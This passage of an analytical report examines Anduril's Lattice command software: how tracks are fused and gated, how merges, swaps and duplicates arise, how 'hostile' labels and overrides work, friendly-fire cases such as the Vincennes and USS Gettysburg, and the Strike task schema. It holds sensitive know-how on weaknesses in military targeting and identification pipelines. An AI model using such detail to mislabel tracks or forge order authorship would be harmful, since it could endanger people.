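A tracking program repeats the same cycle many times a minute. MathWorks' *Track-Oriented Multi-Hypothesis Tracker*, the manual for a widely used engineering tool, describes software that starts, confirms, predicts, corrects and deletes tracks. A new track is tentative until the program receives enough further detections to confirm it.

The program first predicts each track's position at the time of the new report, using the track's last known velocity, and increases the track's uncertainty. If a drone's position error is 50 m and its velocity error is 5 m/s, then after ten seconds without a measurement the position error is √(50² + (5 × 10)²), or about 71 m. The program increases this figure further to allow for the chance that the drone has turned.

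Next comes gating, which rules out pairs of reports or tracks that are too far apart to be the same object. Distance in metres isn't enough for this, because 150 m is a large gap between two precise sensors and a small one between two poor ones. The usual measure is the squared statistical distance:

d² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ(P₁ + P₂)⁻¹(x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimated positions, and P₁ and P₂ are their covariance matrices. In effect, the formula divides the squared distance between the estimates by their combined uncertainty. If both estimates describe the same object and their errors are independent and normally distributed, d² in two dimensions will be below 9.21 in 99% of cases. A program with a 99% gate keeps every pair with d² below 9.21 as a possible match.

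Several pairs may pass, so the program has to choose among them. A common approach, global nearest neighbour, picks the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. MathWorks' *Track-Level Fusion of Radar and Lidar Data in Simulink* gives a worked example of fusion that picks a single answer in this way. Multi-hypothesis trackers keep several possible assignments until later data favour one, which is safer but takes more computing.

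Finally, the program combines the matched estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one:

P = (P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹)⁻¹ and x = P(P₁⁻¹x₁ + P₂⁻¹x₂)

The combined uncertainty P is always smaller than either P₁ or P₂, whether or not the match is right. Fusion therefore improves the estimate when the match is right, but it can also make a bad match look convincing.

### Two drones 150 metres apart

In a hypothetical case, a friendly drone and a hostile one fly side by side, 150 m apart. One sensor, with a position error of 100 m on each axis, detects only the friendly drone. A better sensor, with an error of 50 m on each axis, detects only the hostile one. Both sensors happen to report the true positions.

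The variances, 100² = 10,000 and 50² = 2,500, add up to 12,500. The square of the gap is 22,500, so d² = 22,500 / 12,500 = 1.8, far below the gate of 9.21. If both reports had come from a single drone, d² would be larger than 1.8 about 41% of the time, so this pair would not look unusual. With these sensors, any two reports within about 340 m of each other pass the gate.

If the program has no other information, it merges them. The merged track lies 30 m from the hostile drone and 120 m from the friendly one, because the better sensor gets four times the weight. The operator now sees one track where there should be two, based on both sensors and with a calculated error of about 45 m per axis, smaller than that of either sensor. If the track is labeled friendly, the map no longer shows the hostile drone as a threat. If it is labeled hostile, the map no longer shows the friendly drone, and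 an interceptor may be heading for the area where it is flying.

Better sensors would solve this case, because with errors of less than about 35 m per axis on both sensors, the reports would fall outside the gate. A real fusion engine can also compare height, speed, radio signals and camera images, and Lattice's record has room for all of these. But speed doesn't help much when two drones fly in formation, and a small drone a few kilometres away may be only a few pixels wide in a camera image. The record also has a field for the estimated number of objects in a track, but the software can fill it in correctly only if there is some evidence of a second drone.

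### Other ways to get a track wrong

If both sensors detect both drones, the program has two reports from each sensor and should end up with two tracks. A merger is then less likely, but the program may pair the reports wrongly. Suppose the friendly drone is at 0 m on a line and the hostile one is at 150 m. The poorer sensor reports the friendly drone at 90 m and the hostile one at 70 m, and the better sensor reports them at 10 m and 140 m, all within each sensor's typical error. The correct pairing has a total d² of about 0.90 and the swapped pairing about 0.49, so the program chooses the swap. With these errors and this spacing, in two dimensions, it would choose wrongly a little under one time in five on a single comparison. Each track's history would help to prevent this, but two drones that cross paths or fly close together for a while can still end up with each other's identities.

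A swap is particularly bad when a person has already labelled one of the tracks. In Lattice, an operator's correction to a field is an override, and Anduril's *Override entity components* explains that each node reapplies it whenever the entity updates. The label therefore stays with the record even if the record starts following a different drone. If an operator correctly marked a drone as hostile and its identity then swapped with a friendly drone's, the friendly drone would have a hostile label, and anyone checking that label would see the operator's email address as its source.

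The opposite of a merger is a duplicate, where one drone appears as two tracks. According to *Track Correlation*, a manual from the radar maker Navtech Radar, narrow settings make it harder for tracks to correlate, while wide settings make unrelated tracks more likely to correlate. A 99% gate rejects one true match in a hundred. Lowering the threshold to 4.61 would reject one in ten, and the two drones in the example, at 1.8, would still pass. An operator may mistake a duplicate for a second attacker or for independent confirmation of the first. The duplicate may also stay on the map for a while after an interceptor destroys the drone, making a hit look like a miss.

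Misalignment can cause either problem. If a radar's bearing is off by one degree, every object 8.6 km away appears 150 m to one side. Averaging more measurements doesn't help, since all of them are wrong in the same direction, and the covariance matrix usually doesn't include this error. For a lone drone, the likely result is a duplicate. Two drones 150 m apart can be a worse case, because the misaligned radar's report of the friendly drone may land exactly on another sensor's report of the hostile one. d² is then close to zero, so the wrong match looks better than most correct ones.

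Late data has a similar effect. A drone flying at 40 m/s covers 160 m in four seconds, so a report that is four seconds old can look like a second drone 160 m behind the first. A tracking program can correct for this if the time stamp is right. Lattice's rule about source times stops an old report from replacing a newer one on the same entity, but it doesn't compare the clocks of different sensors. A radar whose clock is four seconds fast can give a stale position a current time, and Lattice would accept it as long as that radar's own reports arrived in order.

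Tracks that have stopped updating are easier to spot, provided the display shows the time of the last measurement. In Anduril's sample code, a track expires five minutes after its creation, though developers can set other times or keep renewing it. A drone at 40 m/s would fly 12 km in five minutes, so a symbol left at its last position would be of little use.

The last failure, counting the same data more than once, is harder to see on a map. Suppose a radar's track has an error of 100 m. A second system receives the track over the network and republishes it under its own name, and the fusion program treats it as new evidence. The standard formula then gives a combined error of 71 m, although no sensor has made a new measurement. If the program counts the same track four times, the calculated error falls to 50 m. The real error is still 100 m, so the gate is too narrow and the program may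 reject good reports that fall outside it.

Even tracks from separate sensors are not fully independent. MathWorks' *Introduction to Track-To-Track Fusion* explains that they often share a prediction error because they rely on a common model of how the object moves. If a drone turns sharply, every tracker that expected it to fly straight will be wrong in the same direction. Engineers can combine such tracks cautiously using covariance intersection, which assumes that their errors may be correlated to an unknown extent. If it combines two copies of a track with 100 m of uncertainty, the result still has 100 m of uncertainty. However, it gains less from sensors that really are independent.

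Lattice may well use something like this. Networks like Anduril's, which do much of their processing at the sensor, have a strong need for it because the same track can come back by several routes. The source identifiers in the provenance field would help software recognise a repeated track, provided each system that passes the track on keeps the original identifier. If one system replaces it with its own, the copy looks like an independent report.

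### How often this happens

There seem to be no public figures for how often Lattice merges, swaps or duplicates tracks. Anduril announced four kills in four attempts at Yuma, but that result measures whether interceptors hit their targets and gives little evidence of whether tracks keep their identities when they are crowded together. The sample is also small, and a system that failed one time in four would still succeed in all four attempts almost a third of the time.

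The number of wrong matches depends on the number of tracks as well as the error rate. *Design Methodologies for 21st Century Entity Correlation* (Watson, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, predicts that future correlation software will process millions of entities a day. If software made a million correlation decisions a day and got one in 100,000 wrong, it would make ten wrong matches a day. Most would be harmless, such as merging two fishing boats into one track. But errors would be most common where objects are close together and sensors perform poorly, as is likely with a drone swarm over an air base.

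Operators who suspect a bad track can ask for another look. The code library that Anduril publishes for developers includes task types named "ImproveTrackQuality", "Investigate" and "VisualId", according to Docs.rs' *List of all items*. A camera check would often settle whether an apparent single drone is really two, but it takes time, and an operator facing several drones at once may have only seconds for each.

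### The track numbers of USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner, an Airbus A300, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, one of the most advanced air-defence systems of its time. The airliner was climbing, but people on the ship believed it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might.

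A reused track number may explain part of that mistake. The *Vincennes* was exchanging tracks with other ships over a data link, and in the usual reconstruction the airliner at first had two numbers, 4474 and 4131. The computers correctly correlated the two tracks and kept 4131, and 4474 then went to a different aircraft.

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the *Vincennes*, asked for an update on track 4474. The ship's combat information centre replied that it was descending at 450 knots. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the reply was true but described the wrong aircraft. The airliner was approaching at 360 knots.

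On this account, the radar and the correlation both worked. The captain asked about a track number that no longer belonged to the aircraft he was worried about, and promptly got an accurate, alarming answer about a different aircraft. The answer fitted what the crew already feared, so they had little reason to question it.

It is uncertain how much the number mattered. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper that uses data from the official investigation, treats it as one possible explanation of the confusion over the flight path. A stray IFF reply, the radio answer that is supposed to identify friendly aircraft, contributed to the crew's initial mistake of taking the airliner for an F-14, which the number doesn't explain. In endorsing the Navy's inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman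 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that there were "a number of contributing factors". The investigators rejected Iran's accusation that the United States had shot the airliner down deliberately, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, correctly concluded that the same track was an airliner. He had noticed that the aircraft gave off none of an F-14's electronic emissions, didn't react when the *Sides* pointed its missile radar at it, and was climbing steadily. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, track 4131 "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The ships shared the track over a data link, but Carlson didn't send his assessment because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had better information.

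Lattice would avoid some of this. Its entities have unique identifiers. Unlike four-digit numbers, these can be long strings that no system would reuse. Lattice also shares operators' overrides with every node, so an officer in Carlson's position could relabel the track and the label would change on the other ship's map. But if an operator on that ship then changed the label back, the later entry would replace the officer's. According to Anduril, Lattice keeps the source of only the most recent override for each field, so the overrides record would no longer show the disagreement.

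The numbering problem could also return wherever Lattice connects to another system. In an emergency, people won't read a long identifier aloud. They will use a short name or a track number, and Lattice's record has fields for both. When Lattice feeds another display, as it fed the US Navy's at Lanternfish, both systems have to attach each label to the same object. Correlation can also change which label an object carries, because once two tracks are joined, the primary track represents both. If an operator asks about the secondary track's number a minute later, the software needs to give information about the right aircraft, or at least show that the number has changed.

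## How a track is classified and declared hostile

A track can follow one real object accurately and still have the wrong label. Once Lattice has a track, a person or a program must judge what the object is, whose it is, and whether anyone may attack it. Suppose a camera near the air base shows a quadcopter. It may belong to an enemy, a hobbyist or the base's own security team. Even if it is an enemy's, it may be over a village where the rules of engagement forbid shooting it down.

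The operator sees the first two judgements in a single icon. According to Anduril, Lattice picks the icon from free-text descriptions of the object's type, then adjusts its frame and colour to match the disposition. It looks first for a recognised specific type, such as "MH-60", then for a general one, such as "UAV", and otherwise uses a generic icon for the environment. The text has to match exactly: "CESSNA" doesn't produce the icon for "CESSNA 172", so the same aircraft can look different if integrations name it differently. Developers can label something a "POSSIBLE PERSON" or a "POSSIBLE CAR", but the list of recognised types has no "possible" version of a drone or a missile, so a guess that an object is a missile gets the same icon as a clear identification.

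The icon's type and colour don't show whether anyone may attack the object. On a Lattice map, "hostile" is only a disposition, but in the brevity code that US aircrews use on the radio, it means an enemy they have clearance to fire at. Their word for an aircraft they have positively identified as an enemy, without implying that clearance, is "bandit". If a controller reads "hostile" off a Lattice screen to a pilot, the pilot could take it as clearance to fire when nobody has given it.

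### The fields behind the label

Anduril's entity record allows six dispositions: unknown, friendly, hostile, suspicious, assumed friendly and neutral. Unknown has the value zero, which is normally what a program reads in this data format when nobody has filled in the field. An operator therefore can't tell from "unknown" whether someone tried and failed to identify the track or nobody has looked at it yet. NATO's map symbols have a separate identity, "pending", for tracks that nobody has evaluated. Anduril's current record also has a field for symbols from an existing standard, and using that field might let a unit preserve the distinction.

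A track's disposition, such as "hostile", has no confidence score, although the record can hold the likely error in the track's position in metres and a percentage confidence that a signal comes from a particular type of transmitter. A classifier would produce the same label at 55% confidence as at 99%, unless the developer sets a threshold or records the uncertainty elsewhere.

For encrypted military IFF, the record distinguishes between a correct reply, an incorrect reply, no reply, and a track that hasn't been interrogated. This is more careful than the disposition field because it separates a failure to reply from a lack of interrogation. But Anduril lets users and services override these values, so a "correct" value may be an override rather than an actual reply.

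A separate yes-or-no field marks a track as a threat. Anduril says this means the entity "has been determined to be a threat", but doesn't specify who determines this or how. A track's threat status can differ from its disposition. For example, a friendly drone with failed controls may be about to hit a fuel store. In the version of the record Anduril published in 2025, users can override the disposition but apparently not the threat field. If an operator changes a track from hostile to friendly, the threat mark could therefore remain until the software that set it removes it.

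Target priority records whether a track matches a description on a list of high-value targets, with 1 as the highest rank. A match shows how much a commander wants to hit that kind of target. It doesn't confirm that the track has been correctly identified or give anyone permission to fire.

In the entity record, the closest thing to permission to engage is a type of map area called an engagement zone. Anduril says these zones "allow for engaging an entity" that comes within the zone of another entity. Anduril doesn't say who may create a zone, or whether a person must still approve each shot inside it.

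A friendly machine uses the record's alerts to report on its own condition, such as low fuel, Anduril's example, rather than on threats. Each alert has one of three levels. Lattice can also alert operators to attackers, but Anduril's public description of the record doesn't explain what triggers those warnings. The defence publisher Janes describes a version for Project TALOS, a British base-protection project, that classifies objects autonomously, alerts operators to threats and presents options for dealing with them.

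### Who can set a track to hostile

The source that publishes a track in Lattice also supplies its disposition. Anduril's *Sample apps* lists automated sensor systems, tactical data links and human operators as possible sources of an entity's attributes, and the published documentation does not restrict the "hostile" label to people. A radar's software could therefore label a track hostile in its first report, before any operator has seen it, or Lattice could receive the label from another unit over Link 16.

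An override replaces the published value on the map without changing it at the source. In Anduril's example, a surveillance tower publishes a track as unknown, and an operator following the unit's procedures changes it to suspect. But Anduril allows "a user or service" to make overrides, and the example override in Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, the reference for one of Lattice's code libraries, sets a track to hostile. According to Anduril, whoever makes an override asserts that they are certain of the change. An operator can at least be asked to be certain, but a service is a program that only checks whether its conditions are met.

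Overrides also protect an operator's decision from software less than manual correlations do, because the published rule is that the last write wins. If an operator marks a drone friendly and a classification service marks it hostile two seconds later, the hostile label would stand under this rule until someone changes it back. An override can have the status "pending" or "rejected", so an installation may be able to hold or block such changes, but Anduril hasn't published a rule that gives a person's override priority over software's.

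Anduril's *Auto Reconnaissance*, a sample program for developers, relabels tracks and creates tasks without an operator's approval. It checks every incoming entity, and if a track that isn't friendly comes within five miles of a friendly asset, it changes the track's disposition to suspicious and tasks the asset to investigate. The rule is crude enough that, as Anduril describes it, a neutral airliner passing four miles from a friendly asset would be labeled suspicious. The demonstration uses simulated objects and only orders an investigation, so it is not evidence of how Anduril's weapons behave. But a developer could make a similar program label tracks hostile by changing one value.

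Anduril's marketing is consistent with automatic labelling. In a profile published by the conference organiser IDGA, the company says its counter-drone system automates the "detect-track-identify phases of the kill chain" and helps human operators counter threats. It is unclear from the profile whether "identify" means determining that an object is a drone or that it is an enemy's drone.

Anduril leaves the most important decisions to the customer. A unit has to decide how much evidence makes a track hostile, whether one sensor is enough, whether an officer must confirm the label, and what the label permits. If the unit accepts a hostile icon as the positive identification that weapons tight requires, whoever wrote the classification rule has largely decided what the crew may shoot at.

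### Sources of identity

Operators and software have several ways to work out what an object is and whose it is:

| Source | What it can establish | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military IFF | An aircraft has a working transponder with the current friendly code | The transponder is off or broken, the code is out of date, or the interrogator is faulty |
| Civil transponder | The identity an aircraft broadcasts for itself | The pilot turns it off, or someone broadcasts a false identity |
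| Military data link | Where a friendly aircraft reports itself to be | The link drops out, or software attaches the report to the wrong track |
| Flight plan | A known flight should be in the area | The flight is late or diverted, or the plan never reached the unit |
| Radio signals | The type of transmitter | Both sides use the same drone, or the drone flies without transmitting |
| Image classifier | The type of object | The object is too far away, badly lit or unlike the training images |
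| Behaviour rule | The object is moving as an attacker might | A friendly aircraft returning to base also flies towards it |

None of these directly establishes that an object is hostile. IFF and data links can show that an aircraft is friendly, while cameras and radio receivers mostly show what type of object it is. People or software usually have to infer that an object is hostile from a combination of this evidence, including the absence of friendly signals.

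An identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogator sends a coded question, and a transponder with the right key sends a coded answer. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because an aircraft may fail to reply for many other reasons.

Suppose an area contains 100 friendly military aircraft, 40 civil aircraft without military transponders, and ten hostile aircraft. If 98% of the friendly aircraft answer correctly, the aircraft that don't are two friendly, 40 civil and ten hostile, so only ten of the 52, about 19%, are hostile. If civil transponders correctly identify all 40 civil aircraft, 12 unexplained tracks remain, and ten of them are hostile. Treating silence as hostile then looks much more reasonable, but a crew that shoots at all 12 will attack two friendly aircraft.

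A missing transponder reply is even less informative for small drones, since many friendly ones have no military transponder. A unit that flies drones near its own air defences needs another way to recognise them, such as position reports over a data link, and needs to know when that method stops working.

### How often a hostile label is right

A classifier can be accurate by the usual measures and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 tracks cross an area in a day and ten are hostile. The classifier labels 95% of the hostile tracks correctly and wrongly labels 2% of the others as hostile. On average it produces:

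- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct hostile labels;
- 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 false ones.

Of the 29.3 tracks labeled hostile, 9.5 are hostile, or about 32%. The classifier mislabels only one harmless track in 50, but harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1.

The reliability of a hostile label depends on the proportion of tracks that are hostile. If half of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same classifier would produce 475 correct hostile labels and ten false ones, so 98% would be right. A trial in which testers launch many target drones into an otherwise empty sky resembles this case. Its results can make hostile labels look far more reliable than they would be at a base where most tracks are birds, airliners and friendly drones.

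A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a camera has the same error rates as the first classifier, and the system applies a hostile label only when both agree. If their errors are independent, they correctly label about nine hostile tracks and wrongly label 0.4 others, so about 96% of the labels are right. But they also miss about one attacker in ten. The errors may well be correlated, though. The radar might misclassify a large bird that flies at the speed of a small drone, and at a distance the camera might misclassify it too.

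The classifier's error rates can change when its input differs from its training data. In 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson had described. The program first received data from a sensor looking for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, while its reported confidence suggested about 90%. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, so the 25% is a poor guide to current systems. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is more relevant, because an operator who sees high confidence has no obvious reason to look again.

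Suppose bad weather at the air base reduces the share of hostile tracks the classifier finds from 95% to 80% and raises its false alarm rate from 2% to 10%. It would then label eight tracks hostile correctly and 99 incorrectly. Anduril doesn't appear to have published comparable rates for Lattice. To interpret such rates, a customer would also need to know which objects and conditions the tests covered, and how many of the tracks were hostile.

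### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people. The Army's investigation found that the crew never assessed the drone, according to an account of its report in Stars and Stripes (2025). The day after the attack, anonymous officials had suggested that troops mistook it for an American drone returning to the base, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan*.

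Shortly after 4 a.m., the base received an intelligence report that militia groups had discussed attacking US forces in the area. At 5:30 the crew in the operations centre watched an American drone finish its flight. A minute later their screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but they were watching the American drone land and had a powerful surveillance camera pointed at it. The unknown object was an attacking drone, and it exploded at 5:35. In those four minutes nobody judged it to be a threat or ordered people to take cover.

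The radars didn't determine whether objects were drones. Crew members told investigators they hadn't seen the drone on their screens, and described two objects they had taken for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The investigators blamed the crew and its leaders for a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". They also found that the crew was exhausted and badly trained, and that an enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift, so the crew didn't feel fully able to make important decisions. Four months earlier, Army Central, the command above the base, had refused its request for an air-defence system that could shoot down drones. The Army also refused a request for a better radar.

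At Tower 22, the label "unknown" was accurate but didn't prompt anyone to act. Better classification might have helped by drawing attention to the object. Software could also require a decision about every unknown track within, say, 30 seconds, but at a base with many birds it would keep interrupting the crew for no reason. Even a late decision would have been useful, because ordering people into shelters requires much less certainty than firing a missile.

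### USS *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had launched drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier's strike group that night, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the first jet it fired at as one of those missiles. The jet's two crew members ejected before the cruiser's missile reached it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

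Several sources of identification had failed at the same time. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's IFF had intermittent faults, including out-of-date displays and missing replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted military mode. The sailors on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and had dropped out for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and an early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar problems.

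The plans did not help either, because not every unit had received the air-defence plan for the night and commanders had switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships at short notice. Observers on the *Gettysburg* thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship later fired at two jets that the system had listed as "unknown" instead of "friendly" and that were flying towards the carrier, as an anti-ship missile would.

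The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. If IFF had been working, the lack of a friendly reply would have been some evidence that the jets were not friendly. With a faulty interrogator it was almost no evidence, but the sailors had no reason to discount it unless they knew about the fault. Lattice can record that a sensor is degraded or not operational, but this appears in the sensor's details, and the IFF field on the track itself would show only "no response".

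The response to the mistake was also slow. Air Force Times reports that word of possible friendly fire spread after a voice message, "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain, an officer supervising the action, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

Investigators concluded that the captain of the *Gettysburg* had made the wrong decision, given all the information available to him, and that the people around him had failed to help him understand the situation. Task & Purpose reported that they also found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the incident. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup"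 on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Its account of this incident doesn't mention the faulty IFF or Link 16.

The equipment clearly mattered, though. TWZ reported that one Navy officer told reporters the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the service had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system. Better training might have led the crew to question the display, but they would still have needed another working way to identify the track.

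### Friendly fire in 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data also list the losses as friendly fire.

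Neither source establishes how the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets, and no official finding on the cause seems to be public. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays press reports, based on preliminary assessments, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles. If that is right, investigators will need to know what the pilot saw and what controllers said. If a ground battery fired, its radar, IFF and classification software would matter more. No published account connects Lattice with Tower 22, the *Gettysburg* or the Kuwaiti shootdown.

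Another case is too recent for any findings. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). This phrase could mean that the other crew mistook the F-16 for an enemy, or that they chose a legitimate target and their weapon homed in on the wrong aircraft.

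## How an order becomes a task for a machine

Once a track has a label, a person or a program can order a machine to do something about it. In Lattice that order is called a task, and a service called Task Manager delivers it and records its progress. An order to switch on a sensor and an order to bomb a truck use the same kind of record and go through the same stages.

### The stages of a task

Anduril uses "agent" for whoever or whatever carries out a task. An agent first publishes a catalogue of the tasks it can perform. According to Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, Lattice doesn't send an agent any task that isn't in its catalogue, so a surveillance drone that lists only "VisualId" and "Investigate" can't receive an order to strike. But the catalogue doesn't show which of the listed tasks anyone is currently permitted to order. A unit could perhaps remove strike tasks from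 the catalogue under weapons hold, although Anduril doesn't describe using it that way.

An operator normally starts a task by choosing a machine in Lattice, filling in the details and pressing "Execute Task". Anduril's *Integrate an agent* sets out the stages that follow:

1. Sent: Lattice has sent the task to the agent.
2. Machine receipt: some system on the agent has received it.
3. Acknowledged: the system that will do the work has acknowledged it.
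4. "Wilco", short for "will comply": the agent intends to carry it out.
5. Executing: the agent is carrying it out.
6. Done, successfully or not. Nobody can update the task after this.

These stages are progress reports, and none of them requires a person's consent. In Anduril's sample code, the agent reports that it is executing a task as soon as the task arrives. An agent may also reject a task, for example because it is beyond the agent's capabilities. A "wilco" can reflect a human decision when the agent is a person, but a drone's software sends the same message automatically.

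### Who or what gave the order

Either a person or a program can create a task. Anduril's *CreateTask* reference describes a task's author as "who or what" is creating it. The author is a user if someone clicked a button, and a service if a program sent the request. A sample in Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* creates a reconnaissance task in the name of "example-service". The Auto Reconnaissance demonstration also creates its tasks without an operator.

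Lattice records who created each task and who last updated it. The creator entry never changes, according to Anduril's *GetTask*. Either entry can be a user, a system or a team, and either can have an "on behalf of" entry. If a program acts for an operator, the record can therefore name both. This would help an investigator distinguish an operator's own click from a program's action in the operator's name, but only if the developer fills in the "on behalf of" entry.

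The field naming who last updated a task is less useful after an accident. If an operator changes the target and the drone then reports that it has started, the field probably names the drone. Lattice numbers each version of a task's definition and can return earlier ones, so the operator's change may still be recoverable.

A more basic problem is that the first name may be false. In another sample on Anduril's page, a script enters "operator@example.com" as the author, though the comment above that line calls the author a service. Anduril doesn't explain whether Lattice checks this entry against the script's login credentials. If Lattice doesn't, a program could sign an order with a person's name.

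### The Army's memo on access and logging

An official warning about another Anduril project shows why log-ins and logs matter here. In July 2025 the Army announced an agreement with an Anduril-led team to prototype Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2 (U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025)). On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official in the Army's chief information office, signed a memo recommending that the Army treat the prototype as "very high risk". The extract Stone published for Reuters includes the words "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of press coverage, lists unrestricted data access for any authorised user and a lack of activity logging among the memo's findings.

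If the same faults had affected tasking, a user without authority to give orders might have been able to send one, and the Army might have had no independent log to check the author field against. The memo doesn't establish that this was possible. It covered a whole platform, with software from Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies, so its findings can't be assumed to apply to Lattice's task service.

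The Army told Breaking Defense that it had mitigated several of the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that most of the problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work. Anduril said that the memo described an outdated version and that the issues had been addressed.

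By August 2026 every application had to pass code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment, according to an Army official in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). These checks are good at finding flaws in code, but they may not reveal that a unit has given too many people permission to create tasks, because the software would be working as configured. Who can create tasks now matters in more units, since the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead NGC2's common data layer (DefenseScoop, 2026).

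### The published task types

Anduril's tasking page describes 19 types of task. It has no date, but stored copies exist from December 2024 and November 2025. The current overview tells developers to get a list from their Anduril representative instead, so the published types may be out of date. Judging by their names and fields, they fall into these groups:

| Purpose | Task types |
| --- | --- |
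| Search and watch | AreaSearch, VolumeSearch, Scan, Map, Monitor, Shadow |
| Examine one object | Investigate, VisualId, ImproveTrackQuality |
| Move or wait | Transit, Loiter, Marshal, SetLaunchRoute |
| Aim a camera | GimbalPoint, GimbalZoom |
| Use a payload | ReleasePayload, Smack, Strike |
| Check the result | BattleDamageAssessment |

A Strike task can specify:

- the target, which is either an entity or a fixed point;
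- which payloads to use, and how many;
- how many seconds from now the strike should occur;
- the bearing of the attack run and the angle of the glide slope;
- the range of permitted ingress angles;
- the minimum and maximum height above the ground for release.

Smack has the same fields except the last two. Anduril doesn't explain the name or when a developer should use one or the other. ReleasePayload needs only a payload, a quantity and a target, with an option for a precision release. The payload could be a bomb or a box of medical supplies, so an installation that required extra approval only for Strike tasks might allow a ReleasePayload task to drop a bomb without that approval.

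If a Strike order's target is an entity, a swapped track would send the weapon after the wrong truck. If the target is a fixed point, the weapon hits whatever is there when it arrives.

A task can also include a copy of the target's record. Lattice doesn't update that copy during execution, so an agent that needs current data has to request it. If an operator relabels the truck as friendly a moment after ordering the strike, the copy still has the hostile label. The attack may continue unless the drone's software checks the live record or someone cancels the task.

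The timing field has a similar problem. Anduril doesn't specify whether "from now" starts when the operator gives the order or when the machine receives it. Lattice can retry delivery to machines with poor connections, so an order to strike in 60 seconds might arrive 40 seconds late. The drone could then have 20 seconds left or 60, depending on how its developer read the field. Developers can set a latest delivery time for a task, which would keep very old orders from arriving.

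### Approval in the public schema

The public schema for a task has no field for who approved an attack, under what authority, or which weapons control status applied. The full definition in the code library on Docs.rs contains the task's version, specification, author, latest editor, status, times, related tasks, description and a few fields for delivery and replication. The current request for creating a task has no field for approval, authority or weapons control status either, and none of the published task statuses means "awaiting approval".

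This shows only that the check isn't in the public interface. There are several other places where it could be:

- The operator's screen could require approval before "Execute Task" works, because Lattice creates the task only after someone presses that button.
- The installation could refuse Strike requests from any account that lacks permission to make them.
- A customer could put an approval field inside a custom task. Anduril's *Define a task* explains that Lattice can carry a custom task without knowing its format in advance.
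- The weapon could have its own arming switch or a separate confirmation.
- Another system could control the weapon, with Lattice only recording the task. The schema has a setting for tasks executed elsewhere.

Some data formats do include authority. Docs.rs' *peat-schema 0.9.0-rc.10*, an open format unrelated to Anduril, has fields for authorisation chains and compliance with rules of engagement, but its developers warn that real weapon control systems need additional safety interlocks. An approval field prevents nothing unless software or hardware blocks firing when the field is empty, so the absence of such a field from Lattice's schema is weaker evidence than it may seem.

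### Dividing one goal among several machines

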